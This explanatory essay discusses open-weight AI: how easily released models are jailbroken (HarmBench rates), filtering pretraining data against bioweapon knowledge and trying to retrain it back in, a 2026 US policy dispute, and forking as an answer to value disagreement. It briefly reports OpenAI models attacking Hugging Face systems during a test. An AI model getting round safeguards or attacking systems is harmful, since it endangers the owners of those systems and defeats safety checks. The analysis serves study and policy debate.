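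The released models were fairly easy to misuse even with their safeguards in place. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the smaller model complied with 1.3% of plainly worded requests but 31.5% of those that people had written to get round its refusals. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models' limited ability is the public's main protection. That is reasonable for Apertus 1.5, which trails the best models, but publishers can't rely on limited ability as open models improve. The team also withholds its manual test criteria because they could help malicious people, so most outsiders have to trust its judgement that the models were safe to publish.

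### Knowledge a model never learned

A developer can make a safeguard last longer by keeping dangerous material out of the training text, because someone who forks the model can't easily add knowledge that pretraining left out.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Before training, they removed documents that could help someone make a biological weapon. An automatic filter flagged documents with suspect vocabulary, and a classifier then checked those more carefully. The researchers also trained a model on the unfiltered text for comparison.

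The filtered models contained much less knowledge of the dangerous subjects and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on text about biological threats, but the models still resisted after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after pretraining gave way sooner, by a factor of more than ten according to the researchers.

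For comparison, the charity's tutor needs only 9 million tokens of training. Someone who wanted to undo the filtering would have to find or write far more text than that, on a subject where good text is scarce and the people who have it are often careful with it. The filtering resisted up to 300 million tokens of training, but more might undo it, and a well-funded group with the right documents could probably go further. It might not need to, because O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information when somebody put it in the prompt. Connecting the model to a search engine could therefore weaken the protection.

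Filtering also works only for harms that depend on specialised knowledge. A model can learn to write a convincing fraudulent email from ordinary text, and removing everything that teaches persuasion would leave a model that writes poorly. Programming is similar, because much of what helps an attacker break into a system also helps its owner protect it.

Only whoever pretrains the model can choose to filter its pretraining data, and every fork inherits that choice. A university that studies vaccines might want to restore the missing biology but struggle to do so. If the developer published the filter and a description of what it removed, the university could at least see what the model lacks, though publishing the removed documents would defeat the purpose of filtering.

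### The American dispute over open weights

In July 2026 the argument over open weights became a national policy dispute in the United States. Chinese open models were catching up with the best American ones. One of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, had beaten leading American models on some tests, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. American officials were considering whether to restrict access to Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would look into whether Chinese companies had stolen American intellectual property, and that it could impose sanctions if they had.

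More than 200 startups wrote to the administration on 22 July to oppose a ban, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Two days later, a group of larger companies published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Its 25 initial signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing. OpenAI soon joined. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signatories, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation.

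The signatories argued that open weights increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They acknowledged that developers lose control over weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they didn't think a ban was the right response. They said that attackers increasingly use advanced AI and that defenders therefore need comparable models to study and resist the attacks. They also said that outsiders may be unable to detect when a closed model fails, and that relying on a few such models creates single points of failure.

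An incident that same month supported part of their case. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face's systems during a test. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CNBC that the company first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5. The model's safeguards could not identify Hugging Face as the defender, so the company switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and contained the attack "very quickly". Keeping the weights of OpenAI's models private had not prevented the attack.

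This is one case, described by a company whose business depends on open models. Anthropic could reduce the problem by giving verified defenders a version with fewer restrictions, but they would have to apply before an attack, and Anthropic would decide who qualified. With an open model, Hugging Face needed nobody's approval. An attacker wouldn't need approval either, which is why critics object to open models.

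Companies' positions don't always match their commercial interests. Nvidia gains from open models through its chip sales, and companies that sell access to closed models would gain from limits on free competitors. Yet OpenAI signed the letter, and its president, Greg Brockman, said he had taken no part in talks with the administration about banning Chinese models. IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026) describes both OpenAI and Anthropic as lobbying for more restrictions, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's signature. Anthropic did not sign, but that doesn't show that it wants a ban.

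Part of the dispute concerned distillation, training one model on another's answers. TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'* reports that OpenAI signed as the White House was accusing China of stealing from Anthropic. The signatories asked policymakers to pursue unlawful copying through targeted legal measures and leave the technique alone. This distinction matters to small developers because a broad rule against distillation could restrict permitted projects as well as those that break a company's terms. Hugging Face, for example, trained SmolLM3 partly on answers from Qwen, whose licence allows it.

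A ban on Chinese models would also affect people who had never dealt with a Chinese company, because many American forks start from Qwen or DeepSeek models. A ban could stop Hugging Face from hosting those forks in the United States and stop American charities or newspapers from using them, even though the original licences still allowed it. If the charity's tutor were one of these forks, the charity would have to choose another base model and repeat the training and testing. Someone who already had the weights could still use them to commit a crime.

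## Does the freedom to fork settle whose values an AI should serve?

Where the law allows people to fork open models, groups that disagree about how a model should behave can each train their own version. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues report in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, said the company trusted the community with such a powerful technology rather than "a centralized, unelected entity". If forking works as its supporters hope, nobody has to settle whose values an AI should serve, because each community can decide for itself.

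### Why the right answer would not be enough

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) argues that an AI that follows human values should not simply do what people's behaviour shows they prefer. People sometimes want things that harm them, want to control how others live, or have learned to expect too little. An AI could follow moral principles instead, but then somebody has to choose them.

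Gabriel thinks that training models on the correct moral theory would not settle whose values an AI should serve, even if we could discover that theory. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, he starts from the fact that reasonable people hold conflicting beliefs about how to live, and that evidence and argument will not bring them all to agree. Anyone who built a single morality into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it. The task is therefore to find principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair.

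Gabriel considers three ways to find shared principles. People may already support some of the same principles for different reasons, as many do with human rights. They could ask what principles they would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society, a thought experiment Rawls called the veil of ignorance. They could also vote or combine their views in some other way. All three methods are meant to produce principles for everyone, whereas forking lets each group keep its own.

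### A hundred fundraisers and one model

Suppose 100 fundraisers share an open model that drafts their donation letters to the public. Sixty of them (group A) want letters that state the facts plainly. Thirty (group B) want letters that make readers feel guilty, and they think this is justified when children are hungry. Ten (group C) want letters that appeal to religious duty. A model trained on the majority's view would suit group A but disappoint the other 40 people.

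Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model could serve people who disagree.

| Form of pluralism | What the model does | What a fundraiser gets |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Gives the whole range of reasonable answers | A letter of each kind, or advice that covers all three |
| Steerable | Faithfully follows whichever perspective the user specifies | The kind of letter she asks for |
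| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population would | A plain letter 60% of the time, a guilt-inducing one 30%, a religious one 10% |

The first name comes from the "Overton window", the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it.

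Distributional pluralism would be a poor choice for the fundraisers. If they all used such a model, 46% of letters would match the user's own view (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46), compared with 60% for the majority model. It is more useful for simulating how a population would answer a survey.

The three definitions each describe a single model or system, so a set of forks doesn't strictly fit any of them. It comes closest to steerable pluralism, since a user can choose a perspective by choosing a fork. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of AI decisions in different organisations, likewise treats differences between organisations as mainly a matter of steerable pluralism.

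Steerable pluralism requires the model to represent the chosen perspective faithfully. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can change its answers on request without faithfully representing that perspective. A fork can fail in the same way, as R1 1776 did when it kept repeating official Chinese positions when answering in Chinese. This failure can be hard to detect from the answers alone. In one area that *Whose Alignment?* tested, some models made decisions with about equal accuracy but differed greatly in how well they followed the organisation's way of reaching them.

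Separate forks don't provide Overton pluralism, because each fundraiser sees only the letters her own fork writes. Modular Pluralism tries to provide it by connecting models trained for particular communities to a general one. But *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this design needs another model to combine the models' answers. Someone would have to train that additional model and decide which communities to include.

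### The argument for forking

The usual terms for this argument come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People unhappy with a firm, an organisation or a state can leave (exit) or stay and press for change (voice).

Forking is an unusual kind of exit. Berg and Berg (2020), in *Exit, voice, and forking*, describe it as a group seceding with a copy of the existing institutions, which it then changes. The essay *Exit and voice in free/open source software* treats it as a third option, because a user whose request the developer refuses can ask or pay another programmer to make the change. Applied to AI models, the argument has five premises:

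1. People disagree reasonably about how a model should behave, so any single model will go against some of them.
2. People who lose a decision about an open model can leave and take the work with them. CoinDesk contrasts this with Facebook, whose employees can quit but can't take its database.
3. Leaving costs little enough for the losers to do it.
4. The people in charge would lose something if others left, so they also listen to those who stay.
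5. What a group does with its own copy is mainly its own business.

If all this is true, most people will end up with a model they can accept, and nobody has to decide whose values are correct. Reasonable people clearly disagree about values, and anyone with the weights can copy them, although a fork can't easily undo what a model learned in pretraining. How hard it is to leave, and how leaving affects the people in charge and everyone else, vary much more from case to case.

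### What happened when programmers forked Node.js

Node.js is a program that runs JavaScript code on servers. In 2014 the company Joyent controlled the project, and several leading contributors were unhappy with its slow releases and with the company's role. Late that year they started a fork, io.js, which a committee of contributors ran in public. They published its first full version in January 2015. In February, Joyent announced plans to move Node.js to a neutral foundation. The io.js developers agreed to join, and in September the reunited project released Node.js 4.0, which combined the work of both projects.

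The contributors left, and within a year they had gained the say they wanted in the original project. Joyent had set up an advisory board shortly before the fork, so it might have given up some control anyway. But the fork must have made delay look risky, because the people leaving had written much of the code. Programmers also relied on a shared collection of add-on packages, so a lasting split would have inconvenienced both sides.

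The developers of open AI models depend much less on the people who fork their models. Meta can train its next Llama without help from the makers of Llama forks. Forks may even strengthen the developer they were supposed to discipline because, as Seger and colleagues point out, a company can build the best ideas from forks into its own products and hire people who already know its models.

The io.js developers could also do all of the original project's work on ordinary computers. People who fork a language model can afford to change its tone but usually can't afford to pretrain its successor, so their threat to leave is only a threat to keep using the old model.

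Reuniting two models is also harder. The Node.js developers could read both sets of changes and decide which to keep. If two groups have trained their models on opposing answers, averaging the weights produces a model that neither group chose and that may work badly.

Users of language models rarely all need the same model, so a fundraiser can switch without disrupting her colleagues' work. Cryptocurrency users, by contrast, need to use the same currency as each other. Asparouhova, in *Do financial incentives increase the threat of forks?*, notes that people who fork a cryptocurrency need to bring along its ledger, its community and partners such as wallet companies, as well as its code. *Disruptive Secession Displaced* reports that early commentators saw such forks as an easy way out, but that this option has become less available as the networks have matured.

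### Who can afford to leave?

Suppose a fork of the fundraisers' model costs $3,000 a year to train, test and update, and each fundraiser would pay up to $150 a year for a model that reflects her view. The 30 people in group B can split the cost at $100 each, so they make a fork. The number of fundraisers with a suitable model rises from 60 to 90, group A loses nothing, and nobody has to change their mind.

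Group C's ten members would have to pay $300 each, so they keep the majority's model. At these prices a group needs at least 3,000 ÷ 150 = 20 members to afford a fork. Cheaper chips would hardly help, because most of the cost of a small fork is people's time.

If all 100 fundraisers shared the cost of two forks, they would pay $60 each and everybody would have a suitable model. But groups A and B would have to agree to pay for letters they didn't want, and forking was meant to make that kind of collective decision unnecessary.

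Making a fork and keeping it running takes skill as well as money. In *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history*, Kelkar (2026) argues that the movement for open software set out to free computer users but ended up freeing developers. He doesn't blame anyone for this, because circumstances changed. In the early decades, most computer users were research laboratories and other organisations that often wrote or altered their own programs, so access to the code was directly useful to them. Most people who use a chatbot today couldn't retrain one. Kelkar expects the open-weight movement to face the same problem, because its supporters want open weights for different purposes and will have to decide whom they mean to free.

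Supporters of forking can reply that only one person needs the skill, since thousands of others can download the result. Users of "uncensored" models on Reddit mostly rely on other people's forks, but they need someone with the right skills to share their taste. Seger and colleagues describe AI developers, including those in open-source communities, as fairly similar in wealth, culture, gender and location, although they say open-source communities are often more inclusive than technology companies. A group with few programmers may wait a long time for someone to make the fork it wants.

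A community that has finished a fork still needs a way to run it. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, call weights "inert" without the computers, software and interfaces that let people use them. Small models will run on a laptop, so this is a smaller obstacle for a letter-writing tool than for a model the size of R1.

### Who decides inside a fork?

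A fork serves whoever controls it, and that may not be the people who use it. When the charity forks its writing tutor, its staff decide how frank the tutor should be with the adult learners. The learners might find another tutor, or the charity might let them vote on sample replies, though the right to fork doesn't oblige it to consult them.

*Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025) aims to give users a stronger position. It calls an AI loyal if its community owns it, controls it and has aligned it with the community's consensus. This definition gives no guidance for when there is no consensus. Suppose 18 of the 30 fundraisers in group B want to send guilt-inducing letters to everyone, while the other 12 want to spare pensioners. Neither side has the 20 members it needs to afford another fork, so they have to vote or compromise. They face the same problem that made them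 leave, though in a smaller group that agrees on more.

The proposal also conflicts with the freedom to fork. Oh and colleagues want people to need a community's approval to use its model. If that included making a fork, the 12 who lost the vote would need permission from the 18 who won it. A community that promises its members they can leave freely with the model has to accept that some may use it in ways the rest dislike.

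### The people who receive the letters

The count so far includes only the 100 users. Suppose group B's fork writes to 5,000 members of the public, and some recipients with dementia respond by giving away money they need for heating. Ninety fundraisers still have a model that suits them. The recipients never chose the model, and they can't escape its effects by making their own fork.

Gabriel discusses the philosopher John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. This principle would let group B choose the tone of its letters but not exploit confused people. Someone then has to decide when a persuasive letter becomes exploitation, and group B is badly placed to judge because it benefits from the letters.

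Gabriel also considers letting each society align its AI with its own principles of justice, which resembles giving each group its own fork. He gives three reasons why this would not be enough: some societies support oppressive practices, decent groups with different moral views still come into conflict, and advanced AI may be a global technology that is hard to divide along national lines. The first two reasons apply to forks as much as to countries, but the third is weaker for open models, since forks do divide the technology, at least after pretraining.

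Supporters of forking can fairly reply that the recipients have no vote over a closed company's model either, and that the law against defrauding vulnerable people applies whichever model wrote the letter. The harm to outsiders is therefore no argument for giving one company control over everybody's values. But the developer of an open model can't stop group B from using it, as a company that serves a closed model can, so outsiders have to rely on courts and regulators, which usually act after the harm has happened.

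Research on shared resources helps explain why outsiders are easy to overlook. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the work of Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize for showing that communities can manage fisheries, forests and irrigation systems without private ownership or state control. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tend to have clear boundaries, including rules about who belongs, and let most of the people affected by the rules help change them. In a fishing village, the people who belong and the people affected are largely the same, because those who overfish the bay run out of fish themselves. The fundraisers could set clear rules about who belongs to their group and still leave out almost everyone who receives a letter.

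In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) propose giving affected groups a formal share in decisions about high-risk uses of AI, including a veto. Nobody has tested their scheme, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how to identify legitimate representatives. For example, the recipients of fundraising letters have no organisation to represent them, and a charity that spoke for people with dementia might be competing for the same donations.

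### Does leaving make things worse for those who stay?

Hirschman saw that exit can undermine voice. If the parents who care most about a failing public school move their children to private ones, the school loses the people most likely to improve it. Something similar could happen to the fundraisers. While everyone shares one model, groups B and C make up 40% of its users and could campaign together for a choice of letter styles. After group B leaves, the ten people in group C make up only 14% of the remaining 70 users.

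The protest over GPT-4o looks like the reverse case. Lai cites research on online platforms showing that people protest more when leaving is costly and they have few other ways to be heard. Many users felt that their companion existed only in ChatGPT, so they had no other service to move to and campaigned instead. This fits Hirschman's theory but doesn't show that users would have kept quiet if they could have left.

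Leaving a project doesn't always reduce a group's influence over it. The Node.js developers were listened to because they left, but the project needed them back. The majority of fundraisers don't need group B, and may be relieved to have the arguments end. Group B could still be useful by publishing its training data and tests, which group C might adapt for its own fork.

Separate models might also drive people further apart. Someone who always asks a model whose answers fit her politics will meet fewer good arguments against her views. None of the studies discussed here measures whether forks have this effect, and people already choose newspapers that fit their views. A single model carries risks too, because it exposes everyone who uses it to the same slant. Sorensen and colleagues cite research showing that results become more unfair when many decision-makers use the same algorithm. For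 example, if every employer used the same model to sort applications, a person it wrongly rejected might not get an interview anywhere.

The harm from separation depends on what the models disagree about. It does little damage if two groups of fundraisers send letters in different styles. It would be worse if two forks gave their users different accounts of whether a vaccine works, because the users could no longer settle an argument by checking the facts.

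Splitting into groups also leaves each group with fewer resources. Tan and colleagues describe how several European countries used public computing to build models for their own languages. The models were useful, but dividing the computing among the projects left none with enough to build a leading model. European developers are increasingly working on multilingual models. Data on how people use open models is also scattered, which makes it harder for developers to learn from the models' failures.

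### Sharing one model

Forking is only one way to handle disagreement, and *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) shows why people overestimate it. The paper distinguishes four meanings of "democratising" AI: letting more people use it, develop it, profit from it, or govern it. In their other 2023 paper, Seger and colleagues conclude that publishing models helps development most and governance least. Programmers gain influence, but the wider public gains little say over which risks are acceptable or what developers should be allowed to release. Even the decision to publish a model's weights usually belongs to the company that made it.

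Marin, which didn't yet exist when they wrote, goes a little further by inviting public comment, though its staff still decide.

Seger and colleagues prefer to involve the public directly. A developer could collect views through an online platform, or convene an assembly of people chosen by lot. Such an assembly could include people who receive fundraising letters as well as people who write them. Its members would still have to decide how to weigh their different views. Sorensen and colleagues give a formula for this:

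w = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) ÷ n]^(1/(1−α))

Here each u is the score one person gives a model, n is the number of people, and α sets how much extra weight low scores get. At α = 0, the formula gives the ordinary average. As α increases, the result moves towards the score of the least satisfied person. At α = 1, the formula would divide by zero, so the geometric mean replaces it, which is the nth root of the product of the scores.

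Suppose the fundraisers score two models out of ten:

| | Group A (60) | Group B (30) | Group C (10) | α = 0 | α = 1 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority model | 10 | 4 | 1 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 1 |
| Compromise model | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6 |

The majority model does best on the ordinary average, and the compromise does best on the other two measures. Mathematics can't determine which measure is fair, so people have to decide that first. A score of 7 may also mean different things to different people. The developer can ignore the result unless it has bound itself to follow it.

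The fundraisers could avoid the compromise by sharing one model that each can adjust within agreed limits. All 100 could then have the letters they want, and group C would need only a line in the system prompt instead of a $3,000 fork. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes a technique that adapts one model to a group's preferences from a few examples at the time of use, which costs much less than maintaining a separate model for each group.

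This works only if the model can really adopt different views, and post-training may have made that harder. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to survey questions with those of people in several countries, using a distance that is 0 when the two sets match exactly. For Google's Gemma model with seven billion weights, post-training raised the distance from Americans' answers from 0.36 to 0.52, and from Japanese answers from 0.33 to 0.51. Nearly all the models they tested moved away from the human answers, though GPT-3 barely changed on the American and Japanese ones. These figures measure how well a model reflects a population, and a model that does so poorly could still follow instructions well. But if a model writes a weak religious appeal whatever the prompt, group C may need a fork after all.

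Someone also has to decide which perspectives a model should exclude. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a developer may want to rule out some, such as hateful ones, and that the choice can be subjective or arbitrary. A project could publish its limits in a charter, as the Apertus consortium has done with its principles, so that people who object can see what the limits are.

Public institutions could fill some of the gaps that forking leaves. Tan and colleagues want public money to pay for running and post-training models as well as pretraining them, and want publicly accountable institutions to host them. In the fundraisers' case, group C can raise $1,500 of the $3,000 it needs, so a grant for the rest would give it a fork. Officials would then have to decide which minorities deserve grants, and taxpayers might not want to fund religious letters. Gabriel sees voting as one way to make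 such decisions legitimate, because people would then have endorsed the principles they are subject to.

These arrangements can be combined. The fundraisers could use an adjustable open-weight model with limits set by an assembly, and a group that thought the limits unfair could still fork it. Group B could use the same freedom to remove the rule that protects people with dementia. A regulator could then fine Group B's members for the letters, just as it could if they had written them by hand.
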